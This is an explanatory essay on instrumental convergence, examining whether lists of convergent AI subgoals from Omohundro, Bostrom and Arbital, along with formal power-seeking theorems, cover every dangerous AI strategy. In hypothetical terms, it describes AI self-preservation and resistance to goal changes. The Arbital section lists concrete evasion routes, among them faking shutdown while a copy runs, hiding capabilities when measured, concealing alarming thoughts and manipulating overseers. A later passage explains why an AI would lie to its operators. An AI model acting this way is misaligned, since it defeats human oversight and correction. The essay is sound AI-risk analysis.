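# Do convergent instrumental subgoals cover every dangerous AI strategy?

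## Convergent subgoals and the lists that have been made of them

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. It matters to the study of AI risk because nobody knows what a future AI system far more capable than people would ultimately aim at. If the thesis is right, we can still predict that such a system would try to stay in operation, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Researchers have drawn up lists of these shared intermediate goals since 2007, and many arguments about how an AI could cause a catastrophe (mass death, or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future) start from one of these goals. Whether such a list covers every dangerous plan depends on what it contains and how its makers arrived at it.

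### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. More processors would let it calculate more digits, and since the digits never run out, it could always use more processors. Acquiring computers therefore becomes an instrumental goal, as does acquiring the money and electricity to run them.

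The computers would still help if the final goal were making paperclips, or counting the grains of sand on a beach, instead of pi. Getting them is a convergent instrumental goal, which Bostrom defines as one whose attainment would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Both ranges matter. Social standing helps a person with nearly any project, but it would do little for an agent already stronger than everyone else put together.

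A convergent subgoal is a category of plans that share a function. For example, "gain computing power" includes both renting servers and breaking into a university's network. Nearly all the entries on the lists below are categories, though some are much narrower than others.

Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The two theses together lead to the worry that drives this literature. A very intelligent machine can't be counted on to care about people, and even one whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to take as many resources as it could and to remove threats to itself. Bostrom notes in a footnote that humans might be such a threat, and they are also made of matter the machine could use.

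### Omohundro's drives

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first lists. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), he named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His better-known list is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. There he defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have them.

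Omohundro's running example is a robot built to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the edited transcript of a short lecture on the paper, explains the reasoning behind each drive in turn, starting with self-improvement. A robot that speeds up its search algorithm plays better chess from then on, so a single change benefits all its future games. Self-modification is also risky, because a change that slightly altered the robot's goal would last just as long. The robot therefore has reason to model itself carefully and to state its goal explicitly as a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes.

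The next drive is towards rationality, in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit the inconsistency to take their money. A system that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove such weaknesses before anyone finds them.

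Two further drives concern the utility function itself. An agent has reason to protect it from alteration, since a later version with a different goal would work towards that goal instead. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters so that it burns books. An agent also has reason to protect whatever measures its success. Suppose the chess robot counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to win actual games, it has reason to prevent the register from being corrupted. But if its goal is a high number in the register, it can raise the number without playing, much as a laboratory rat with a wire in its pleasure centre will press a lever and ignore its food.

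The last drives are the most obvious. A robot can't win games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot also has a reason to acquire them and use them efficiently, and it has no built-in reason to care who loses them as a result.

Five years later, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, regrouped the same material into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Self-protection now includes guarding the utility function, as well as making copies of oneself and scattering them so that no single accident destroys them all. Resource acquisition includes trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get what others hold. Creativity, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains as a push to find new and more efficient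 ideas, no longer has its own heading. Omohundro's reasoning changed little over these years, but he redrew the boundaries between the drives, so the number of entries on such a list should not matter much.

### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom credits Omohundro's work as pioneering but avoids the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel. Most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, he points out, and nobody would call that a drive. He offers five categories:

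- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around to act.
- Goal-content integrity, his term for keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to work for its present goals later on if it still has them. Bostrom thinks that for software this is in a sense more basic than survival: a program that can copy itself may have little stake in any particular copy, provided that something with the same goal carries on.
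- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. Bostrom restricts this to improvements that earn their cost, and cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- Technological perfection. Better technology gets more of a valued output from the same inputs. This covers faster algorithms as well as self-replicating spacecraft.
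- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check, and check again, that it had really made 32.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to most of these, and how far each one holds for an arbitrary goal is a separate question. But his list of five has lasted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still introduces the idea through Omohundro and Bostrom, and gives self-preservation as the most obvious candidate, followed closely by the preservation of final goals.

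### Arbital's longer list

Arbital was an online reference work whose pages on AI alignment came largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. Its page *Convergent instrumental strategies* has dozens of entries, nested several levels deep. The page starts by imagining that a developer wants an AI that carries out useful tasks, but an obscure error gives the AI a different goal, which is to fill as much of the universe as possible with copies of a certain setting in a patch of computer memory. The pattern happens to look like a tiny paperclip. The working test for including a strategy on the list is whether it serves this goal without having anything in particular to do with paperclips, since such a strategy would probably serve many other goals too.

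The entries fall under three headings. "Material resources" includes gaining control of matter and computing hardware, defending them, preventing competitors from arising, building general-purpose factories and sending probes to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts those galaxies out of reach. "Cognition" covers thinking efficiently and fast, modelling the world accurately and running experiments. Most of these entries are more detailed versions of items on Bostrom's list, although none of his five items is specifically about preventing competitors from arising.

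The page departs furthest from its predecessors under its third heading, "Early-phase growth", which covers the period when humans can still stop the AI. An AI would then have reason to keep its programmers from editing its goals, for instance by convincing them that its present goals suit them or that an edit would be unjust. To avoid shutdown, it could persuade them to leave it running, or let them believe they had shut it down while a copy ran elsewhere. It could train its overseers by rewarding their behaviour, and place them in situations where it can defend them against some apparent threat. It could also make its abilities appear low when measured, hide thoughts that would alarm an observer, and avoid any open move until victory was nearly certain.

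The page also lists seven strategies that its compilers judged not plausibly convergent. Four are reasons a hopeful reader might give for an AI to let humans live: to trade with them, to preserve the knowledge in their DNA and culture, because they might one day contribute to paperclip science, or because the AI already has enough resources.

### Where the lists agree

Even Arbital's catalogue could be extended. All five of Bostrom's categories can be described as getting more resources under the control of agents that share one's goals. This description suggests further subgoals. An agent could create or protect others with the same goals, or win existing agents over to them. It could also trade, which gets agents with different goals to act as if they shared its own. If trade is useful, so is holding things that other agents want, even things the agent has no use for itself. Money and social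 influence are the obvious examples, since the agent can exchange them for many other things.

Their absence from Bostrom's five probably reflects the case he had in mind. He concentrates on a superintelligent agent, and in the passages on technology and resources he considers one that faces no significant rivals or opposition. Such an agent doesn't need to bargain with anyone. Bostrom concedes that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways not yet fully understood.

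The table shows which items have an entry of their own on each list.

| Item | Omohundro, 2008 | Omohundro, 2013 | Bostrom, 2012 | Arbital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeping its goals | yes | part of self-protection | yes | yes |
| Improving its own thinking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Better technology or efficiency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gaining resources | yes | yes | yes | yes |
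| Guarding the measure of its success | yes | no | no | no |
| Preventing rivals | no | no | no | yes |
| Persuading or manipulating people | no | as a means to resources | no | yes |
| Concealment and deception | no | no | no | yes |
| Trade | no | as a means to resources | no | rejected as a reason to spare humans |

The lists agree on the first five rows, which cover what an agent would do if it were alone in the world. Except for the one about guarding the success measure, every disagreement concerns how the agent deals with other agents who can help or hinder it.

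### The place of deception

Deception is not one of Bostrom's five categories, but it follows from them when someone can interfere with the AI. Suppose the AI that computes pi runs in a company's data centre, and its operators would shut it down or retrain it if they learned that it planned to take over every other machine in the building. If the AI revealed the plan, it would lose its existence, its goal or its chance at more hardware, so three of the five categories each give it a reason to keep the plan hidden. When the operators ask what it intends, refusing to answer may alarm them as much as confessing would, and the same three reasons then favour a false answer.

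The inference holds only if the operators can stop the AI, would stop it if they knew the truth, and lying offers the AI better odds than honest alternatives such as bargaining or giving up the plan. If nobody can stop the AI, it gains little by misleading anyone. This fits with Arbital listing concealment under early-phase growth, and it may be why Bostrom, who was focused on an agent that no one could effectively oppose, did not give deception its own heading.

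An agent with suspicious overseers could also change its goals instead of lying about them. Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity include an agent that loses good deals because potential partners cannot trust it. Such an agent might do best to sincerely adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let others verify the change. Whether an agent benefits more from acquiring acceptable goals or from pretending to have them depends a good deal on how well others can inspect it.

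Deception is thus an odd member of any list that includes it, because the other entries are things an agent would pursue, while deception is a means of getting them. Merging Bostrom's two categories of improvement gives what has become the standard list: self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement (of cognition and technology) and resource acquisition. Deception often appears as a fifth entry, though it came to be included in a different way.

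### Prediction and inventory

Omohundro and Bostrom were both trying to show that an unfamiliar mind can be at least partly predictable. Bostrom describes three ways to anticipate what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, we can predict its behavior from the goal they meant to give it. If it began as a copy of a human brain, we can predict its behavior from what we know of that human. The third way is to look at convergent reasons, and it is the only one that works with almost no knowledge of the final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel at some point.

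Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent values, but he denies that anyone could predict what actions it would take to do so, since it might use clever and counterintuitive plans or even physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. Similarly, a weak chess player facing a strong program cannot predict its next move but can be fairly sure that it will win.

Omohundro and Bostrom drew up their lists to show that some of what an unknown agent would do is foreseeable. An inventory of dangerous strategies would have a different purpose. The lists include strategies that are useful for many goals, whether or not they harm people. Arbital's page, for example, includes general-purpose factories and accurate models of the world. By the same test, a plan that served only a few unusual goals would be left out, however many people it killed. Bostrom also didn't claim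 that his list was complete; his thesis is only that "several" convergent values can be identified.

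## What a claim of completeness says

The standard list is complete if every dangerous plan an AI might adopt falls under one of its entries. Omohundro and Bostrom made a different claim, that most AIs would have reason to pursue each entry. Either claim can be true while the other is false, but they are easy to confuse because both concern how much of an unknown AI's behaviour the list captures.

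### Convergence

Arbital gives the most exact version of the claim about most AIs. It uses a simple description X, such as "transport matter and energy efficiently", to divide all the strategies open to an agent into those that fit X and those that don't. X is a convergent strategy if, for most goals with a short description, the best strategy fits X. A maker of paperclips, a maker of diamonds and a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed would follow different plans, but if nearly all such plans included efficient transport, then efficient transport would be convergent.

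"Most" requires some way of counting goals. Arbital suggests taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language, and keeping those that work as utility functions and that an agent could feasibly plan with. X counts as convergent if at least 90% of these seem to imply a best strategy inside X. Arbital calls the 90% arbitrary, and the count is a thought experiment, so in practice people judge by intuition whether X would pass. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a lower threshold, counting a goal as convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it.

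X is convergent only if no strategy outside X is better for most goals, so showing that X would help is not enough. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket would too, and it would leave you more money for everything else you want to do. General descriptions meet this condition more easily than specific ones. "Acquire resources" is a plausible candidate, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is not, because there is probably a better way to get them.

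So far none of this mentions danger. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

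An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the last claim, which does not follow from the first. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that the leading arguments establish the last claim, uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even the last claim is only about what many agents would do, so it doesn't rule out other agents causing a catastrophe in some other way.

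### Coverage

The coverage claim is that all or nearly all dangerous plans fall in at least one category on the list. An invented example shows how either coverage or convergence can hold without the other. Suppose there are 1,000 possible AIs, each with its own final goal and best plan, and the list has a single entry, "gain resources".

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that gain resources | 300 | 600 | 900 |
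| Other plans | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All plans | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Convergence holds, because 900 of the 1,000 plans gain resources, which meets Arbital's threshold of 90%. But 60 of the 360 dangerous plans don't gain resources, so the list leaves out a sixth of them.

The general relationship is simple. Let *c* be the share of all plans that fall in the category, *p* the share of those plans that are dangerous, and *q* the share of the remaining plans that are dangerous. Then the share of dangerous plans that the category covers is

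*cp* / (*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

This is at least as large as *c* exactly when *p* is at least as large as *q*. So a category that includes 90% of all plans includes at least 90% of the dangerous ones if plans inside it are at least as likely to be dangerous as plans outside it. The example assumes they are less likely to be dangerous (33% against 60%), and coverage falls below 90% only because of that assumption. Someone who thinks that gaining resources is what makes an AI dangerous would reject it. If none of the 100 plans outside the category were dangerous, coverage would be 100%.

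Coverage can also hold without convergence. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 plans gain resources, and that these include every dangerous plan. Gaining resources would then be far from convergent, but anyone who watched for it would catch every dangerous plan.

So a defender of completeness has to argue that plans outside the listed categories are rarely dangerous. Arbital's main example of an exception to resource acquisition is an agent with a small, bounded task and a penalty for having a large effect on the world. Such an agent would take only what it needed, which gives the argument some support. But engineers deliberately made this agent unambitious, so the example doesn't show how dangerous the other exceptions are.

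A longer list will normally cover more. If each of five categories covered 90% of plans, and their exceptions were independent, only one plan in 100,000 would fall outside all five. The exceptions are probably related, though. An AI whose task ends tonight has little use for more hardware, and for the same reason little use for surviving until next year or having the same goals then.

The example counts every possible AI once, but developers don't pick goals at random. Arbital describes convergence as a property of the whole space of possible agents and says explicitly that it is not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. Someone preparing for a catastrophe would care more about the AIs people are likely to build, and if many of those came from the 100, the list would miss much more than a sixth of the danger. The definition of convergence also concerns an agent's best plan, but an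 AI that misjudges its situation could follow a plan that is bad for its own goal and still kill a great many people.

### All or nearly all

A single counterexample refutes the claim that the list covers all dangerous plans. Arbital warns more generally that the space of possible minds is very large, so a claim about every one of them has many chances to be false.

A claim that a list of subgoals covers "nearly all" dangerous plans can be true despite a few counterexamples, but it has no definite meaning until someone says how to weigh the plans. A list could cover 99% of possible dangerous plans and still be a poor guide if the remaining 1% included the easiest ones to carry out. Since one successful plan could cause a catastrophe, the likelihood of the plans outside the list matters more than their number.

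### Motives and conduct

Suppose an AI has the unusual final goal of minimising the number of people. It breaks into a biology laboratory's systems, tricks the staff into unknowingly making a pathogen, and hides the evidence. Two entries on the list, gaining resources and deception, describe much of what it does, and the list also explains why it wants the laboratory. But the list doesn't explain why the AI kills people, because killing them directly achieves its final goal.

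If Bostrom's AI that calculates pi kills people, it does so because they might interfere with it or because it can use the matter they are made of. The list accounts for both reasons. This is coverage of motives, meaning that the listed subgoals explain why the AI does the dangerous thing. The list provides only coverage of conduct for the AI that wants fewer people, meaning that its plan includes behaviour of a listed kind, whatever the motive.

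The difference affects how people can use the list. A security team that watches for break-ins could catch either AI. A developer might instead try to remove an AI's reasons for gathering resources, for example by giving it a task that it can finish with what it already has. That might make the pi calculator safe, but it would not remove the other AI's reason for killing people, and might only lead that AI to look for a method that needs fewer resources.

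It is easier to show that the list covers an AI's conduct, but that claim can become trivial. Every AI uses electricity and has to stay switched on while it acts. If that counts as gaining resources and preserving itself, the list covers every plan, dangerous or harmless. To be informative, the claim needs a threshold, such as gaining more resources than the developer provided, but some dangerous plans may then fall below it. For example, an AI that already controlled a nuclear arsenal could fire it without acquiring anything more.

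### Two kinds of gap

The list might omit a subgoal that is convergent. Bostrom mentions a possible source of these in a footnote. A superintelligent agent might think it fairly likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. This could give it new convergent reasons for action, which would depend on what sort of simulation it thinks it is in. For example, it might want to please whoever runs the simulation. That could perhaps count as self-preservation, but nobody would have predicted it from that word alone.

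*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) raises a similar possibility about its own mathematical model, in which the agent always finds the best strategy. The paper suggests that a model of agents with limited reasoning could reveal further convergent goals that only such agents have, such as acquiring computing power, learning logical truths that take a lot of computation to work out, and becoming more rational. All three fit under self-improvement or resource acquisition, so they fill gaps in the model more than in the standard list. Still, they are some evidence that what gets onto a list depends on the kind of agent its makers had in mind.

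The other kind of gap is a dangerous plan that serves no convergent subgoal. For example, an AI with the rare final goal of reducing the number of people could serve that goal directly by killing them. Adding more convergent subgoals to the list would not explain this plan.

In the invented example, suppose someone notices that 920 of the 1,000 plans prevent rival AIs from arising, including 45 of the 60 dangerous plans that the list missed. Preventing rivals is therefore convergent, and adding it to the list leaves only 15 of the 360 dangerous plans uncovered, or one in 24. If those 15 serve only rare goals, no other convergent subgoal will cover them. A defender of completeness would have to argue separately that such plans are unlikely, or that they always involve some listed conduct.

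### What defenders of prediction by category assert

Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to the objection that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable, so nothing useful can be said about what it would do. They distinguish two types of unpredictability. As a planner becomes more capable, its particular plans become harder for a human to predict, but certain properties of the outcome become easier to predict. For example, a weaker chess player can foresee that a strong program will win. They describe Omohundro's subgoals as "large classes of possible strategies", and compare them to the class of strategies that put the board into a winning position.

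The chess comparison answers the objection, but it gives less support to a claim of completeness. We know a chess program is trying to win, so every successful plan ends in a win by definition. When an AI's final goal is unknown, the definition of success doesn't guarantee that every successful plan gains resources. To expect plans to gain resources, we need the convergence argument, which applies to most goals but not all.

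Bostrom also holds that we can predict the subgoals but not the actions, and his thesis is only that "many" intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the subgoals.

Arbital presents convergence as a caveat to Vingean uncertainty, the difficulty of foreseeing the exact moves of an agent smarter than oneself. It compares the real world to a very complicated game that opens with a choice between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. We can be fairly sure that a strong player would choose the first option, even if we don't understand the rest of the game. But the page restricts any such claim to "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization".

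The strongest wording is on the companion page to If Anyone Builds It, which says that many dangerous strategies are useful for the vast majority of possible final goals. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that there are exceptions, and the one they describe is an AI that cares deeply about humans. If every exception were like that, convergent subgoals would cover every dangerous strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that every exception is, and their case for alarm requires only that most AIs would be dangerous.

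A footnote in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* comes closer to claiming completeness. It suggests one could argue that all plausible convergent subgoals are forms of power or contribute to it, though the paper doesn't make that argument. If the argument succeeded, "seek power" would cover every convergent subgoal, including those nobody has thought of yet, but not dangerous plans that serve no convergent subgoal.

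None of these writers claims that the list covers every dangerous plan. The AI researcher Alexander Turner gets much closer with his conjecture that AI catastrophes come from seeking power. The others may well be right about convergence, but anyone who cites them to show that the list is complete is adding that claim themselves.

### Making a list exhaustive by enumeration

The most obvious way to get a complete list is to keep collecting entries until no new ones turn up. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues have done this on a large scale in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which covers AI risks of all kinds, from discrimination to weapons. They searched the literature, asked experts for suggestions, and extracted the risks from existing lists. By March 2026 their database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

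Some risks appear in very few of those documents. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, so someone who read ten of them at random would have roughly an even chance of never coming across the idea. Collecting many lists helps, but a database of published risks can only contain what somebody has already thought of and written down. There may be other risks even when a search stops finding new entries.

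Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by whether a human or an AI causes them. They put 21% of the risks they coded under "Other", because the source was unclear or the risk arose from humans and AI together. An "Other" class makes any classification exhaustive, but readers learn very little about a risk from seeing it there.

### Division by yes-or-no questions

Safety engineers use fault tree analysis to make sure they have considered every way a system could fail. They start with the failure they want to avoid and ask a series of questions about it. If the possible answers to each question are exhaustive, as "yes" and "no" are, every possible failure falls on some branch of the tree. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) applies the method to society-wide harms from AI technology. Its tree has five questions and six types of risk.

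| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

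Later questions come up only if the answer to the earlier ones is yes. For one of the paper's stories, about a "production web", the answer to the first question is no. Many companies automate their management and then their workforce, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. No single group created the web, and by the time people realise that it no longer serves them, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. The web then depletes farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

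Critch and Russell describe the first type as a hedge. The other five all refer to what the creators expected or intended, so without the first, they would leave out technology that has no identifiable creator. A division can look exhaustive and still rest on an assumption that excludes some cases. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on these grounds, because it assumed that the creators of an AI system share a single intention.

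They also point out that being exhaustive doesn't make a taxonomy useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would include every disaster without teaching us anything. They chose accountability because it helps show where new risks may come from and which policies might prevent them.

The tree sorts risks by the intentions of the people who made the AI, not by the AI's strategy, which makes it less useful for working out what a dangerous AI would do. If the pi calculator seized the world's computers, the disaster could fall under any of the first four types, depending on who built it and what they expected. The tree's completeness therefore doesn't guarantee that a list of strategies is complete.

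Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the same method for events that kill all or almost all humans. They ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. They state that the resulting five categories are exhaustive. But every plan in which only an AI intends to kill falls into a single category, whether it uses a pathogen or an army of drones. An AI that kills everyone as a side effect of gathering resources belongs with the unintentional cases. The categories also cover only killing, so they exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

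One could turn the standard list into such a tree by asking whether a plan gains resources, then whether it preserves the AI, and so on down to "none of these". Every plan would have a place in the tree. In the invented example, asking whether a plan gains resources sorts all 1,000 plans, but 60 of the dangerous ones fall in the half of the tree that the list doesn't cover.

### Derivation from a principle

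A derivation could in theory guarantee that the list is complete and still give informative categories. It would start from an assumption about what agents are like or what a catastrophe requires, and show that every dangerous plan falls into a listed category. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model derives resource seizure from assumptions about a rational agent. This shows that resource seizure belongs on the list, but not that the list is complete. A proof of completeness has to start from what makes a plan dangerous.

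Such an argument might start from the premise that people would try to stop a catastrophe if they saw it coming. A plan that causes one must therefore involve deceiving or overpowering them, which are listed kinds of conduct. If sound, this argument would apply even to plans that no human has imagined, which enumerating plans cannot do. Its weak point is the assumption that people would see the catastrophe coming and act. In the production web story, the change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it, and nobody has to deceive them.

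A derivation also covers only the agents that fit its assumptions. Many arguments in this literature assume that an AI has goals and optimises for them, often by maximising expected utility. Thorstad notes that this assumption may not be obvious. If some dangerous AI systems don't work this way, a derivation that assumes they do would not cover them.

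## Whether theories of rational choice yield the list

Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove that rational agents with almost any goal would gather resources, stay in operation or seek power. Their theorems don't define danger, so they can't prove that the list covers every dangerous strategy, but they are still the best test of how much of the list follows from a principle. If rational choice alone implied every entry, we would have some reason to think that Omohundro and Bostrom hadn't simply listed the subgoals that occurred to them.

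### Resources in a universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. At each time step, an agent chooses an action for every region. Many actions require resources, which the agent has to divide among the regions, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It always follows a strategy that maximizes this total.

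A resource is anything that makes further actions available. Energy and matter are resources, and so are a technique for turning one material into another and whatever an agent needs to travel to a distant region. Resources in this sense are never a burden, because an agent with more of them can still do everything it could do before.

Now suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. Suppose also that it could carry out a project there that yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If the surplus would let the agent reach a better result elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This also holds if the agent cares mildly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere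 than it could possibly lose there.

A toy example called the Bit Universe illustrates the result. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent might care equally about two regions, each with four 0s, and not at all about a third region of four bits. Using only the two regions it cares about, it would have to burn four of their eight bits to turn the other four into 1s. If it also burns the whole third region, it needs to burn only two of the eight and ends up with six 1s.

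Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of humans as living in one of these regions. If the agent is indifferent to the region, it burns nearly everything there. If it cares about the region, it turns some of the bits into 1s and burns the rest. People who wanted a different pattern lose out either way. Only the burning comes from gathering resources. The agent rearranges the region because it values the result, so that harm comes directly from its final goal. A formal argument for resource acquisition therefore already contains a harm that the list doesn't explain, although the agent still needs energy to inflict it.

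The model also counts against two reasons people give for expecting a powerful AI to leave us alone. Space holds far more resources than the Earth, but the agent in the model can take both. It would spare the Earth only if stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible because each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with us, as some people expect, but only while trading got it more than it could take by force.

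The model is less informative about the rest of the list. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so nothing can destroy it or improve its thinking unless the modeller adds a special rule. Such a rule might make all the agent's later actions ineffective once certain regions enter certain states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that such additions are somewhat ad hoc. The agent's way of scoring regions also never changes, so it has no need to protect its goals. Someone could derive nearly every entry by adding enough rules like these, but the entries would then follow from the added rules rather than from the principle.

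### Power and symmetry

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a model without regions or resources. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent receives that number as a reward when it visits the state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

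They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s*, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and gets that reward whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

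Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a hallway, from which the agent can go on to one of three other end states, B, C or D. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At A, the agent collects the same reward forever, and the average draw is 1/2, so A has a POWER of 1/2. From the hallway, the agent can choose the best of three end states. The largest of three draws is 3/4 on average, so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4.

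If the agent is so patient that only the end state matters, going right is optimal with probability 3/4, because each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best and three of them are behind the right door. This equals the hallway's POWER only by coincidence, since the POWER figure depends on the uniform distribution, while the probability is the same for any continuous distribution. With 99 end states behind the right door, the probability would be 99%. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare A with the hallway itself and go right half the time.

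Independent draws are a strong assumption, and someone who is certain that the agent wants A will not agree that it probably goes right. POWER has the same problem, because if every reward function in the average rewarded only A, A would have more POWER than the hallway. Turner and colleagues therefore consider what happens when the rewards are shuffled among the states. If A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the agent goes left. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four end states, and in 18 of them the 10 is behind the right door. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

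The shuffling works because of a symmetry in the environment. If we relabel A as B, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right, so the right side contains a copy of the left side plus other options. Whenever two choices lead to separate parts of an environment and one part contains a copy of the other, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the part with more options as the part with fewer. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

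If a model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, then avoiding that state is optimal for most reward functions, which is a form of self-preservation. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Deception doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the two-door world contains nobody to deceive. Most reward functions would favour lying only if the modeller added an overseer who could lock the right door and who believed what the agent told her.

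The agent doesn't have to be optimal, either. Suppose it picks at random among the end states whose reward is above some threshold, or among all four if none is good enough. By symmetry it is equally likely to end up in each state, so it still goes right three quarters of the time. The same is true of an agent that looks for the worst state. The result depends on how many outcomes are behind each door and on our ignorance of the agent's goal, and hardly at all on how well the agent reasons.

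A quarter of the reward functions favour the left door, and we can't learn from the theorem what agents with those functions are like. If A is shutdown, they switch themselves off and may be the safest agents of all. But A could equally be a state in which the AI has set off a weapon that destroys everyone, including itself, because whoever builds the model decides what the states stand for. Turner's conjecture that AI catastrophes come from seeking power would rule out dangers behind the left door, but it is a separate claim that the theorem does not prove.

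### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we draw the model. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two doors, splitting A into ten nearly identical end states would give the agent a 10/13 probability of going left. If agents behave this way, perhaps we could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it will do.

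A defender could reply that some differences matter more than others. Many goals are sensitive to the difference between a world full of paperclips and a world full of diamonds, while hardly any are sensitive to the differences between ten ways of counting sheep. This reply is reasonable, and it is probably enough to defend the conclusion about shutdown. But it relies on a judgement about which differences agents tend to care about, and the theorem doesn't include that judgement.

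Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real goals from shuffled ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would turn him into a criminal. But this doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from a process that was never likely to produce the shuffled versions. The same might be true of an AI with some capacity to learn values from reasonable training.

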